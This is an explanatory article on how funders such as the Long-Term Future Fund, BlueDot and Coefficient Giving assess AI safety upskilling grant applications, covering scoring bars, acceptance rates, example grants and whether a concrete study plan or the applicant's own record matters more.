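# Specificity in AI safety upskilling grant applications

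## What an upskilling grant is and how funders choose

An upskilling grant pays one person to learn the skills or ideas needed to work on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. The money mostly covers living costs for several months, and sometimes course fees, travel or computing. Recipients usually want a career in the field, or at least to find out whether they would be good at it. Funders tend to advise applicants to be specific about what they will study, from what material, with whom, and what they will produce by when. How much that helps depends on how funders decide and on who the funders are, which changed a good deal in 2026.

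An upskilling grant pays for someone to become more capable, whereas a research grant pays for a result, such as a paper, a dataset or an answer to a question. Any project done on an upskilling grant serves mainly as practice and as evidence of progress. Fellowships also develop people, but within an organised programme. MATS, for example, pairs junior alignment researchers with established mentors for several weeks, and funders pay the programme, which picks its own participants. A university scholarship supports a degree, with a syllabus and exams set by the university. Someone on an upskilling grant often has none of this structure, so the application may be the only description of what the money is for.

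In practice the categories overlap. One grant of $43,600 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) covered seven months of both research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and learning machine-learning engineering. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's public payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, lists grants of widely varying sizes. Amrita Nair received $1,000 for three months of upskilling in technical AI safety, to test whether the work suited her. Simon Möller received $65,000 for six months, to work through a curriculum by Jacob Hilton and complete a project. An anonymous recipient received $110,000 for a year of study to prepare for a job in the field. The fund's managers commonly aimed to pay new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry in the same location, so the size of a grant is a poor guide to how highly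 the managers rated it.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund decided

Most of the public evidence on upskilling grants comes from the LTFF, which was run from 2017 to 2026 by EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation in the effective altruism movement. EA Funds reports that the LTFF made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total. The fund managers, who evaluated applications and voted on them, mostly did this for a few hours a week alongside other jobs.

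*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, by Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (August 2023), describes how the Long-Term Future Fund chose which applications to fund. The fund assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The applicant got the grant if the average score exceeded the funding bar, which had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5 but was 2.9 in August 2023.

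Suppose the investigator gives a proposal 4 and two colleagues give it 2 each. The average is about 2.7, which was enough for funding in the spring of 2023 but not that August. If only the investigator had scored it, the 4 would have been enough at either time. By 2023, the default for most applications was a single evaluator, with the chair also reviewing, so the decision could depend heavily on which manager was assigned the application.

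The scores look more exact than they were. Managers were mostly estimating how likely a proposal was to reach the bar, and did not try to track its cost-effectiveness across the whole scale. They scored close cases carefully but gave rougher scores to clear acceptances and rejections, where more precision would not have changed the decision.

The score an application needed depended on the budget. To show donors what an extra dollar would buy, Zhang and Parikh ranked six months of real applications by score, added up the costs from the top, and blended the applications into fictional but representative examples. A six-month budget of $5 million corresponded to a minimum score of 2.5, and $7.5 million to a minimum of 2.0. A fictional $7,500 stipend for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety over four months would have been funded with a budget of only $1 million. A fictional $85,000 grant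 for a computer science PhD whose earlier upskilling grant had produced little would have required the $7.5 million budget.

Zhang also described applications that the managers would neither obviously accept nor obviously reject. A typical one came from a late undergraduate or recent graduate of a strong university, with some signs of interest and above-average ability but nothing exceptional. Some of these applicants wanted to take an introductory AI safety course, or to read and think until they had a detailed view of which global risks were most pressing. Zhang guessed that the median application of this kind fell a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0. The fund's bar was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023, so the same fairly open-ended application would probably have succeeded in October 2022 and failed the following spring.

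Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the funding bar peaked around September 2023 and returned to roughly its early-2023 level once donations recovered. They also describe a $99,330 grant for AI safety websites and other digital infrastructure that the investigator strongly favoured but two colleagues who looked closely found unconvincing. It passed in a vote. The fund generally leaned towards yes when one manager was very excited and the others were lukewarm, because it believed that unusually good grants tend to have one strong supporter before most managers agree on them. An upskilling applicant therefore needed one enthusiastic manager more than several who mildly approved.

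### Acceptance rates and hours per application

The fund's volume grew quickly after 2020, and its acceptance rate moved around.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% |

These figures cover all applications to the fund, including those for biosecurity research, podcasts, conferences and new organisations. None of them, including the 30%, is the success rate for upskilling applications. The last row includes 153 desk rejections, which are applications the fund turned down without a full evaluation. Excluding them raises that row's rate to 23.7%.

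The official acceptance rate for January 2022 to April 2023 is higher than the table suggests. Bergal and colleagues give 37.4% with desk rejections included and 50.0% without them. The few extra months can't explain the gap. The fund received about 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in 2023, or nearly 1,200 over the sixteen months, and the 327 grants it paid out would be about 28% of that. The official figure probably leaves out applications that were withdrawn or still pending. The fund did have a backlog of pending applications in mid-2023, because it had put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its funding bar on hold until it raised more money. About 30% therefore seems a better estimate of an application's chance of being funded in that period.

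In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), fund manager Oliver Habryka estimated that the LTFF had around 1.5 full-time equivalents for some 250 grants a year. If a full-time year is 1,800 to 2,000 hours, and the fund received 878 applications in a year, that leaves a little over three hours for each. This estimate is inferred from two rough numbers, and it is too high because the same hours also had to cover the managers' other work. Habryka guessed that the community-building team at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, had seven or eight full-time staff for 350 to 450 grants. That is about 50 grants per person, against roughly 170 at the LTFF, though Open Philanthropy's grants were far bigger.

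In three hours, an evaluator can read an application, look at some work samples and perhaps write to a reference, but can't get to know a stranger. One EA Funds manager estimated that an applicant known only from the form needed at least five more hours, and often ten, for interviews and testimonials. The LTFF would have needed several times its staff to do this for everyone. Most applicants without a reputation or a referee in the field must therefore have depended heavily on what they wrote in their applications.

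### Who funds upskilling in late 2026

The LTFF announced its closure in August 2026. Parikh, who led the fund by then, gave his personal view of the reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others were making AI safety grants when the fund began in 2017, but by 2026 other grantmakers had set up high-volume programmes, including some for career transitions. Parikh doubted that the field was short of evaluation hours, and thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop deep views about the work itself. The fund's managers also had other projects that seemed more valuable to them. Some of the grants Parikh had been most excited about created legal or reputational trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. His examples of legally awkward grants included grants to individuals, which may help explain why so few large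 institutions make them.

The managers chose not to hand the fund's name to a new team because they saw its record as a product of particular people's judgement. They decided to send about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor.

That successor is the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which EA Funds opened the same month with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. It focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000. The fund's scope includes "training for researchers or practitioners", so an individual who wants to study can still apply.

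The fund exists largely to back founders, though. In its launch announcement, EA Funds argued that a great deal of philanthropic money is about to reach AI safety and that the field has too few organisations to absorb it. It said the field already has many ways to find and develop people, naming upskilling grants among them, but much less support for starting new organisations. The announcement doesn't rule out upskilling grants, but a request to spend six months studying now has to compete with founders' requests. The usual minimum of $10,000 is also well above many of the small study grants that the LTFF made. It is hard to tell yet how TAIF will treat such requests in practice. It promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, but as of early December none appears to be out.

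Much of the LTFF's remaining money went to Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026 to coordinate several funders. Individuals can apply, and Habryka's team imported the LTFF's live applications where applicants had agreed to share them. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how far down their lists to go, so there is no common bar. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. No participant can veto another's choice, so a project can be funded with the support of a single evaluator whom a funder follows, which goes further than the LTFF's preference for enthusiasts. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around October 23. The results do not seem to be public. Anyone who applied after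 the August deadline can expect an answer around January 23, 2027, unless a direct grantor, who can spend a budget without waiting for the round, picks up the application sooner.

For someone who just wants to study, the most obvious large funder is now Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *Career development and transition funding* covers independent study, unpaid internships, graduate degrees and periods of career exploration. One of its example applicants is a recent physics PhD who wants six months for a self-guided machine-learning curriculum and some interpretability projects. The form allows 250 words each for the proposal and the personal statement, so even a very specific applicant has to be brief. Coefficient Giving may turn down promising people who have equivalent money from elsewhere, because it wants its funding to make a difference.

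BlueDot Impact, best known for its online AI safety courses, has become the other main funder. Its smaller programme, *Rapid Grants*, offers up to $20,000 for purposes that include learning, and can cover the learner's time and living costs. The larger one, *Career Transition Grants*, pays $20,000 to $200,000 to people who will work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity, and generally excludes master's degrees and PhDs. By November 2026, according to BlueDot's *Grants*, BlueDot had made 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million (about $3,200 each on average) and 84 Career Transition Grants worth $5.3 million (about $63,000 each). It has already made more Rapid Grants than the total number of grants the LTFF made in nine years, but Rapid Grants also pay for computing, events and travel, and BlueDot does not give a separate count for study.

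Some of these funders share money or evaluators. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot's courses, and in May 2026 it announced that the two would jointly evaluate its career-transition applications for several weeks, with Coefficient Giving making the final decisions. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Coefficient Giving has long distributed, was also expected to contribute about $5 million to the first Lightcone Commons round. An applicant rejected by one funder can apply to another, but some of the evaluators or the money may be the same.

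## Why funders ask for a concrete plan

In September 2024, someone planning an independent AI safety research project asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for advice about funding applications. Parikh replied in the thread, *Any tips on applying for EA funding?* (2024), that he liked applicants to apply to several funders where possible and to point to a concrete plan, "even if it's basic". He also wanted to hear about any tests of the plan they had already made, such as a period of study without a grant. He wanted them to explain why a grant was better than a programme, an internship or a job, or to say that it was worse but that they weren't ready for those yet. Finally, he liked to see an end-to-end theory of change, explaining how the funded work leads to the result the applicant wants.

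Parikh added that nobody needed to do any of this to get funding, but he had found that applications often improved once people had considered these points. He cared about the theory of change mostly because it showed that an applicant had thought strategically about their career.

### How vague applications fail

MichaelA (2021) wrote *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* as a guest manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, the LTFF's sister fund for building up the effective altruism movement. The post was quick and unofficial, but MichaelA thought most of it applied to the LTFF too. MichaelA encouraged people to apply with rough ideas, because managers could ask follow-up questions and were unlikely to reject a promising idea just because parts of it were unclear. Some successful applicants had spent only ten minutes on the form.

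MichaelA later warned that a fund might reject an application quickly because the applicant hadn't made the project's scope, steps or theory of change clear enough, and that the applicant might get no feedback. This warning is in some tension with the original encouragement. The likely explanation, which MichaelA doesn't state outright, is that managers didn't have time to write back to everyone.

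Tom Barnes of the EA Infrastructure Fund gave a similar list of common mistakes in January 2024. The first was an unclear theory of change, and Barnes said he very rarely thought an applicant had considered their path to impact too much. Another was providing too little information, which mattered less for projects that were clearly great or clearly terrible, but those near the funding bar benefited from at least some basic detail. Many people seeking funding to study were probably near the bar, like Zhang's borderline applicants.

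Barnes also warned against filling the page with irrelevant material, and an applicant could be specific in half a page. The fund recommended keeping to 2,000 to 5,000 characters and spending one or two hours on the writing, not counting the time needed to work out the plan.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research, has the strictest rule. Its *Proposal Writing Guidelines* ask applicants to be as clear as possible about what they would concretely do, and state that the foundation cannot evaluate a proposal whose description is "too high-level or vague". Even the shorter pre-proposal must show a concrete plan. A research funder is paying for the result, so it can hardly judge a proposal without knowing the method. The rule applies only partly to upskilling grants, because evaluators can still consider the applicant's ability when the plan lacks detail.

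### What individuals have to provide in 2026

BlueDot has the most explicit requirements. Applicants for its Career Transition Grants should prepare evidence of recent work, a theory of change, a simple budget and milestones (the outputs, tests and decision points they expect). They don't need to know exactly how they will contribute to AI safety, but they need a serious hypothesis, a way to test it, and a plan that would produce useful work or information even if the original path failed.

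BlueDot's application form for its smaller Rapid Grants asks for a plan and a budget and takes about 15 minutes, compared with 45 for the larger programme. Rapid Grant applicants can request time just to explore. It seems reasonable to ask less of someone who wants $3,000 than of someone who wants $60,000.

Coefficient Giving wants evidence that candidates have thought about their plans "in a critical and reasonably detailed manner", including how their intended career would reduce catastrophic risk and how they would get into it. It accepts that the plans may be uncertain or even unlikely to work out. One of its example applicants is a software engineer who wants three months to study for information-security certifications. Another is a computational biologist who wants four months to get up to speed on DNA synthesis screening, the checking of orders for dangerous genetic sequences. Both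 examples are one-sentence sketches that give a subject, a length of time and a goal, but no reading list. A real proposal would need more detail.

Bryce Cai, a past Coefficient Giving grant recipient, planned to use his grant for introductory projects in several areas of technical AI safety, including interpretability. He dropped the plan after SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, which led to a full-time job. Coefficient Giving now presents the grant as a success, so it evidently didn't treat his plan as binding.

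The Transformative AI Fund has published no requirements for study plans. EA Funds describes it as tolerant of failure and open to ideas nobody at the fund would have thought to request. Parikh advises the fund, so his 2024 list is a sensible guide for applicants, but Lundin's team may have different preferences.

Evaluators at the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, where some former LTFF managers planned to continue part-time, are most excited about people with "a concrete vision" of how their work can reduce AI risk, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*. They will still fund a project with a vaguer case if they think it is good enough.

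### What an evaluator can learn from a plan

A plan helps show funders whether the applicant understands the field. In 2020 Asya Bergal, an LTFF manager who later chaired the fund, said that when she assessed people with technical PhDs in other subjects, she checked their academic work and references but also put a lot of weight on whether the proposal made sense and showed an understanding of the topic. The LTFF's later eligibility criteria let applicants for career support demonstrate a strong interest in an area through past experience, credentials, or an application that showed familiarity with the field. Applicants with no relevant experience or credentials therefore had to demonstrate their interest through the application.

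The evaluator can also ask whether the proposed activity would teach the intended skill. In 2020, Bergal listed her reasons for rejecting applications. Apart from obvious misfits, the main one was that the project wouldn't be valuable enough for the long-term future even if it went well. Less often, she lacked strong evidence that the applicant would carry it out well. Her more concrete examples included people who wanted to learn the answer to a question she thought unimportant, and people who wanted to learn about X by doing Y when she thought Y was a poor way to learn it.

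Bergal's list doesn't include vagueness itself, but this is only weak evidence that vagueness didn't matter, because she was giving examples and some vague applications may have failed for lack of evidence about execution. Her objection about X and Y suggests a reason to be specific, though this is an inference from her list. Someone who asks for money to "learn about AI safety" has named a goal (X) but no method (Y), so the evaluator can't tell whether the method would work.

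Naming a method can also count against an applicant if the evaluator disagrees with it. Someone who proposes six months of pure mathematics may lose the support of a fund manager who would have backed the same person to learn machine-learning engineering. Detail alone also doesn't make a project good enough to fund. The Long-Term Future Fund later published fictionalised examples of applications at or just below its funding bar, and all of them had specific aims. In one, the applicant wanted $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable Python programs and measuring the effect on its performance. Most of the examples were research projects. The fund also wrote the summaries itself, so they may be tidier than the original applications.

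Evidence that an applicant has already begun is different from a promise to begin. Parikh wanted to hear about earlier tests, and BlueDot asks for concrete recent action to judge whether the applicant can carry out the transition. A month of evening study also gives the applicant a better idea of how long the rest will take. Evidence of earlier work has probably become more important now that a chatbot can produce a plausible study plan in a minute.

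Parikh's question about jobs and programmes is practical, because an applicant who has already looked into the alternatives saves the evaluator from guessing. When LTFF manager Thomas Larsen evaluated a $50,000 grant for Joseph Bloom's interpretability research, he encouraged Bloom to apply to AI safety organisations as well, because he thought people were generally more productive there than working alone. The jobs were competitive, and Larsen thought the grant was a great use of money if Bloom didn't get one. BlueDot similarly asks what its money would change, though applicants don't have to show that they couldn't make the move without it.

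### Visible progress and the 70% rule

A plan also lets funders and grantees see whether the work is on track. BlueDot says this explicitly. Its grantees send weekly updates on their progress against milestones, with regular check-ins to help decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. For the LTFF, readers have to infer the link between plans and tracking progress from what its managers wrote about pay.

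In the fund's payout report for 2022 and early 2023, Habryka explained why he used the benchmark of 70% of industry pay. He wanted to avoid paying so little that talented people would take industry jobs instead, or so much that grants could attract people who expected little supervision and thought they could "get away without a ton of legible progress". By legible progress he meant progress that someone else could see and check.

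Managers compared the benchmark with the request. If the two were close, they paid what the applicant had asked for. Otherwise they considered an adjustment, and were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. For someone who could earn $100,000 a year, the benchmark for six months was $35,000.

Managers made exceptions. One guest manager said the fund probably wouldn't pay 70% of salary to someone who could earn $300,000, but might pay full salary or more to someone who could earn $50,000. *Reflections on my 5 month alignment upskilling grant* describes an application that offered the fund a choice of paying 50%, 75% or 100% of a contractor's salary. The applicant received 75%, plus money for tutoring and computing.

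The pay cut makes a grant less attractive to someone who only wants easy money, but it doesn't help anyone see what a grantee has done. A plan with outputs and dates would, which is probably part of why funders like it, though Habryka didn't make this argument himself. The plan helps only if somebody checks the grantee's progress against it, and the LTFF's part-time managers had far less time for checking than weekly updates would require.

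### Study plans, outputs, mentors and milestones

The funders here generally favor a study plan but don't demand much detail. Parikh accepts a basic one, MichaelA warns about unclear steps, and BlueDot asks for a plan even for small grants. None of them asks for a reading list or a weekly timetable, though naming the material and the hours is a reasonable way to make the steps clear.

BlueDot is the only one of these funders that explicitly asks people in career transition to list expected outputs. Some of the LTFF's grant records also mention outputs. An anonymous mathematician received $5,300 to study machine learning for three months, with goals that included replicating an interpretability paper. Simon Skade received $35,625 to study the alignment problem independently for three months and publish what he learned. The fund supported these plans, but the records don't show whether the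 planned outputs were the reason.

A newcomer's project doesn't have to produce important research. Another respondent to the 2024 forum question thought a first independent project was fairly unlikely to do so, and that most of the benefit would come from building skills, testing fit, and getting a job or doing better projects later. But people tend to learn most when they sincerely try to do good research, so the respondent advised applicants to take the project seriously and also explain what it would teach them.

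The case for naming a mentor is weaker, and none of the guidance requires one. Barnes recommends giving references because evaluators often contact them and may otherwise struggle to verify an applicant's claims. A mentor who knows the applicant's work can serve as a referee. But a mentor's enthusiasm may not be enough to secure a grant. In the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post on marginal grants, Zhang's borderline cases included people whose fairly prominent mentors were excited about a research project while the fund's managers and some of its advisers were not.

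Milestones matter most at BlueDot, which asks for them in the application and uses them during the grant. Coefficient Giving doesn't list them among its required materials, and Parikh didn't mention them in 2024. MichaelA suggested a related approach, in which applicants describe several ways the project might go and how they would choose between them. That approach suits a study grant well, because applicants often can't know in month one what they should be doing in month five.

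### An invented example

Suppose a software engineer who earns $100,000 a year asks for "funding to learn about AI safety for six months". (Both the request and the revised version below are invented.) An evaluator learns almost nothing from this request except how long the applicant wants funding.

| Addition | Revised request | What it tells the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A job as a research engineer in interpretability | Which skills the applicant needs, and how the study might eventually reduce risk |
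| Material | Jacob Hilton's curriculum for the first three months | Whether the study fits the goal |
| Weekly hours | 40, including 25 of coding | Whether the workload is realistic, and that this is a full-time commitment |
| Replication | Reproduce the main result of a named paper on a small model, then publish the code and a write-up by month six | What there will be to inspect, even if the result doesn't replicate |
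| Mentor | A PhD student in the field has agreed to a call every two weeks and to act as a referee | Who can catch mistakes, and whom to ask about the applicant |
| Midpoint check | If the applicant can't train a small language model from scratch by month three, they drop the replication and practise general machine-learning engineering | How the applicant will notice failure, and what the remaining money would still buy |
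| Budget | $35,000 for living costs and $1,000 for computing | That the request is in line with the 70% rule, and what the money covers |

The applicant should also mention the eight weekends they have spent on the curriculum and link to the code. This may be the most persuasive detail, because the evaluator can check the code today, while most of the table consists of promises. It would help to add that MATS turned them down for lack of machine-learning experience, which explains why they want a grant now instead of a place on a programme.

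An evaluator could still reject the application because they think interpretability is unpromising, the curriculum is out of date, or this engineer could get a suitable job without six months of study. The original request contained too little information for them to raise these objections, but it also gave them little reason to approve it.

The revised request fits BlueDot's Career Transition Grants in size and full-time commitment. Coefficient Giving limits the proposal to 250 words, but the costs can go in a separate budget of up to half a page, and the engineer's work history belongs in the CV. If the proposal is still too long, the breakdown of weekly hours is probably the first thing to cut, since no funder asks for it.

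## Why the applicant may matter more than the plan

An evaluator reading a plan as detailed as the invented engineer's still has to judge how good the engineer is. Some fund managers cared more about the applicant's ability than about the plan, and the LTFF made several grants to people whose plans were loose.

### Paying to find out who is good

Bergal made this argument in 2020, when a physicist asked how the LTFF would assess someone with no record in AI safety. She didn't expect newcomers to have one. She thought some of the fund's most valuable grants paid smart people to move in from other fields, and that most of the value came from the move rather than the work done during the grant. If someone tested their fit and turned out to be good, she had in a sense "paid for a whole lifetime of high-quality AI safety research". Her bar for these grants was therefore lower than for research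 proposals from people she already knew.

In the September 2023 question session that Zhang hosted, one fund manager estimated that the marginal alignment researcher (the last one worth funding) cost about $100,000 a year. Paying that indefinitely is equivalent to a lump sum of $1 million at a 10% discount rate. The manager guessed that a decent number of people would be worth about ten times as much as this researcher, and a few might be worth a hundred times as much. The manager thought the main benefit of many borderline grants was the chance that the recipient would prove surprisingly good.

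Suppose a study grant costs $40,000, and the recipient has a small chance of becoming a researcher worth $10 million who costs $1 million to employ. (This example is invented, apart from the manager's figures.) The grant pays for itself if that chance is better than about 1 in 225. If a poor study plan halved the odds that six months would reveal the person's talent, the chance would need to be better than about 1 in 110. The plan therefore matters, but applicants' chances of becoming such a researcher probably differ by much more than a factor of two.

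The calculation overstates the grant's value because it credits the funder with the whole career. Someone that good might have entered the field anyway, through a fellowship or on their own savings, in which case the grant only got them there a few months sooner. So Parikh's question about why the applicant needs a grant matters even if the study plan doesn't.

The ARM Fund similarly accepts a high risk of failure when success could be very valuable, and it is open to applicants with no AI safety experience if there are other signs that they may do great work. It is also willing to fund applicants who are vaguer about how their work would reduce AI risk, but this may not extend to applicants who are vague about what they would do for six months.

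EA Funds likewise expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. But it applies this argument mainly to new organisations, so it is unclear how much the argument would help someone who wants to study.

One critic suggested that the LTFF should fund anyone above a certain level of talent. The critic argued that this would save evaluators' time and protect unconventional ideas that a few fund managers might wrongly dismiss. A fund manager replied that the fund already gave talent heavy weight and sometimes supported work it was less excited about to help the applicant's career. The manager didn't want to fund people on talent alone, because poor work could make a young field look amateurish and put off capable newcomers. This objection seems weaker for study grants than for research grants, since few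 outsiders will see a beginner's exercises.

### Grants that rested on the person

In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Stag Lynn $23,000 to spend a year "leveling up various technical skills" in order to have more impact in AI safety. The fund's payout report, *August 2019* (2019), mentions programming, theoretical neuroscience and game theory, which aren't an obvious course of study. Lynn also hoped to meet people in the field and help at rationality summer camps, and might also work on a certificates of impact project, meant to help funders with different values coordinate, or work unpaid as someone's personal assistant.

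Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended the grant, was "not yet clear" on which projects Lynn would pursue. His reasons were nearly all about Lynn, whom he considered smart, productive and altruistic, with a record of useful work. Lynn had won a gold medal in the 2015 Latvian mathematics olympiad and had helped try to start an effective altruism group in Latvia, an effort that got as far as creating a website. Zhu thought Lynn would contribute more by building skills and getting to know the community than by finishing an undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job.

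Lynn was living with Zhu at the time and helping with odd jobs, an arrangement that lasted about six weeks. Zhu disclosed this conflict of interest, and the fund added a separate assessment by Habryka, who had a good impression of Lynn's independent strategic thinking. Habryka regarded success in mathematics olympiads as one of the best available predictors of progress on the core problems of AI safety. He also credited Lynn with helping two summer programmes select strong participants and improve their teaching.

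Zhu had lived with Lynn and knew far more than an evaluator could learn from a form, so it is understandable that the plan mattered less. Few applicants have that kind of connection to a fund manager. Zhu wrote up four grants in that round, and three went to a housemate, a friend, or a company run by a friend. He disclosed all of these connections. A former LTFF manager later complained that the fund relied heavily on personal networks, which made known applicants much more likely to get money and promising outsiders easier to miss. Anyone who wants funders to judge people instead of plans has to address this problem, because evaluators can only judge applicants they have some way of knowing.

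The LTFF relied more on references for a larger grant in March 2023, when it awarded $167,480 to Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos to continue their MATS project for six months. Their work built on a paper in which Collin Burns and colleagues searched a language model's activations for a direction that represents whether a statement is true. Because this was a research grant, the LTFF's treatment of a loose plan is, if anything, more surprising than it would be for a study grant.

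Larsen, who evaluated it, asked whether the project would help if it succeeded and how likely the team was to succeed. He was lukewarm on the first question. He thought the method might slightly improve the monitoring of AI systems, but would stop working once developers trained a model against the detector. On the second, he noted that the team "weren't that specific in their grant application" but had listed several ideas in a public post. He found two of those ideas reasonable but not amazing. He expected most of the benefit to come from looking at the model's internals, trying things and adjusting.

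None of the four had an established research record, though they had published several papers. Their output at MATS was reasonable and included the beginning of a replication of the original paper. Strong references from Burns and from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made Larsen much more enthusiastic. Although the application was unspecific, Larsen could also consider the applicants' work and references. An applicant with no public writing and no well-known referee couldn't count on the same treatment.

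Other managers also backed people over projects. Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, although he disagreed fairly strongly with the direction of most of Turner's earlier work. Turner had produced more insight from that direction than Habryka expected, and Habryka ranked the fund's grants to him among its best in recent years. Zhang recommended $200,000 for the three founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform, mainly as an investment in them as people and as a team. The case for play-money prediction markets wasn't part of the decision at the time. But the recipients of both grants had much stronger track records than a typical person asking for money to study.

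### Broad and precise entries in the grant list

The LTFF's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 summarizes most of its grants in one line each. Some of the study grants sound very open-ended, while others name a course, a theory or an experiment.

| Type | Recipient | Purpose, in brief | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Anonymous | Study and gain a background in technical AI | $3,000 | January 2022 |
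| Broad | Luca De Leo | Study and get into AI safety research for 12 months, and work on related projects | $14,000 | August 2022 |
| Broad | Chu Chen | Upskill in technical alignment research for a year | $96,000 | November 2022 |
| Broad | Rusheb Shah | Upskill for six months through self-study and collaboration with researchers | $50,000 | March 2023 |
| Precise | Anonymous | Extend a Udacity course in deep reinforcement learning | $1,400 | May 2022 |
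| Precise | Viktoria Malyasova | Learn infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning under uncertainty, before starting MATS | $4,400 | July 2022 |
| Precise | Amrita Nair | Upskill for three months by working on an experiment proposed by the researcher Evan Hubinger | $5,000 | February 2023 |
| Precise | Naoya Okamoto | Take a university course in the mathematics of machine learning | $7,500 | April 2023 |

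Three of the broad grants supported people for six months to a year, whereas the precise ones paid for a course or a shorter period of study, so the amounts don't show that vague requests earned more. Shah's grant does show that a broad summary could still appear after the bar had risen to 2.5.

The summaries are also a poor guide to the applications. Jay Bailey's entry, for $79,120, mentions only "work in ML for AI Safety", although Bailey's application set out three possible levels of pay. Chen or De Leo may have sent the fund a month-by-month timetable that the summaries leave out. Because the list contains no rejected applications, nobody can use it to tell whether broad requests succeeded less often than precise ones.

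### Specific plans that missed the bar

In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published ten fictional examples of the kind of grant it had very narrowly rejected for lack of money. Each drew on one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months.

One applicant, a software engineer with seven years' experience at prominent tech companies, asked for $50,000 to spend six months moving into a technical AI safety role. He planned to run interpretability experiments on Leela Go Zero, a program that plays Go, complete technical courses and prepare for interviews with AI safety organisations. He had changed careers successfully before, co-ran a local effective altruism group, and had never asked for funding. The grant would have covered half his previous salary, which implies he had been earning about $200,000 a year. Under the 70% benchmark he could have asked for $70,000,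 so his request was below what the fund commonly paid.

Another applicant wanted $40,000 to spend six months exploring AI governance in Washington, D.C., and aimed to speak to more than 50 professionals and apply for several jobs. A British think-tank fellow wanted about $10,000 for an immigration lawyer, because most national-security jobs in the US government require a green card. The fellow had estimated the cost at $9,200 and already had informal job offers from the government. Both applicants had probably given as much detail as they could about the immediate use of the money.

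The fund said in the comments that grants just above the bar looked much like these. It also said it fairly regularly offered applicants less than they had requested so that a grant would clear the bar, although a 20% cut was often unattractive to people with good alternatives. A smaller budget could therefore help an applicant near the bar when a more detailed plan might not.

A specific plan wasn't enough to win a grant in these cases, but it may still have helped. The fund chose them from the most promising applications it had recently turned down, so vaguer ones may have scored well below the bar and been left out. The engineer's plan may even be why he came close to a grant.

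The Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalised cases in November 2024. None is a pure study grant, so none closely matches the engineer's case. They represent applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, but it didn't say which were which. One applicant wanted $40,000 for eight months of research on how coalitions form in AI governance, with respected policy researchers as mentors. This project had a defined method and good supervision but was still only close to the fund's threshold for funding.

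All nine descriptions cover both the project and the record of the applicant or organisation. The governance researcher, for example, had produced more than 50 interviews on the risks of emerging technology and led technical research teams. The fund evidently thought donors couldn't judge these grants from the projects alone.

### Borderline applicants and the price of money

Zhang's borderline applications from August 2023 are closer to the typical request for study money, and some proposed only to take a course or to read and think. The rise in the funding bar from 2.0 to 2.5 turned the median borderline application from an acceptance into a rejection.

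The fund estimated that the 2.5 bar would have ruled out 28% of all the grants it made earlier in 2022, assuming that managers' scores were consistent over time.

A rejection in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the applicant's plan was too vague. Success with an open-ended request in early 2022 is equally weak evidence that such a request would work today. People who give advice based on their own applications may not know how high the bar was at the time.

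In the same Long-Term Future Fund post, Zhang listed what would improve their impression of a borderline applicant: more signs of dedication, a stronger track record, exceptional talent, or other signs of an unusually successful early career. Signs of deceit or reckless unilateral action would count against the applicant. These are all facts about the person, and the list doesn't include a more detailed study plan. But the managers in this account didn't find the specific proposal particularly compelling, so a better one would presumably have helped too.

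Some of these applicants had enthusiastic mentors who didn't persuade the managers, but strong references helped persuade Larsen to fund the four-person team despite his doubts about the research. This may be partly because managers differed in how much they trusted outside evidence. In the September 2023 session, Zhang and colleagues described managers disagreeing about how much weight to give an applicant's useful past work or good endorsements when none of them found the project convincing on the merits.

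The fictional grants in the August post also suggest how much the applicant mattered. The fund would have needed a six-month budget of $10 million to support a junior software engineer who wanted $40,000 to continue alignment research at a notable institution, with some money for upskilling. That is ten times the budget it would have needed to support the physics PhD student who requested $7,500. Neither summary has much detail about the work. The difference in the amounts requested explains some of the gap, and the qualities of the real applicants behind the summaries may explain much of the rest. The fund warned readers that it had left out most of that information, although it gave heavy weight to the applicant's quality and fit with the project.

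It also discouraged people from tailoring their applications to resemble the highest-ranked examples. It described this as unlikely to improve their chances or their eventual impact, because a project's success depended a good deal on the applicant's own interest and enthusiasm. Habryka had a similar doubt in 2019, when he considered publishing a list of projects he would like to fund but wasn't sure he wanted people to optimise for what excited him. Applicants can still be specific by describing their own projects in detail.

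### The plan as evidence about the applicant

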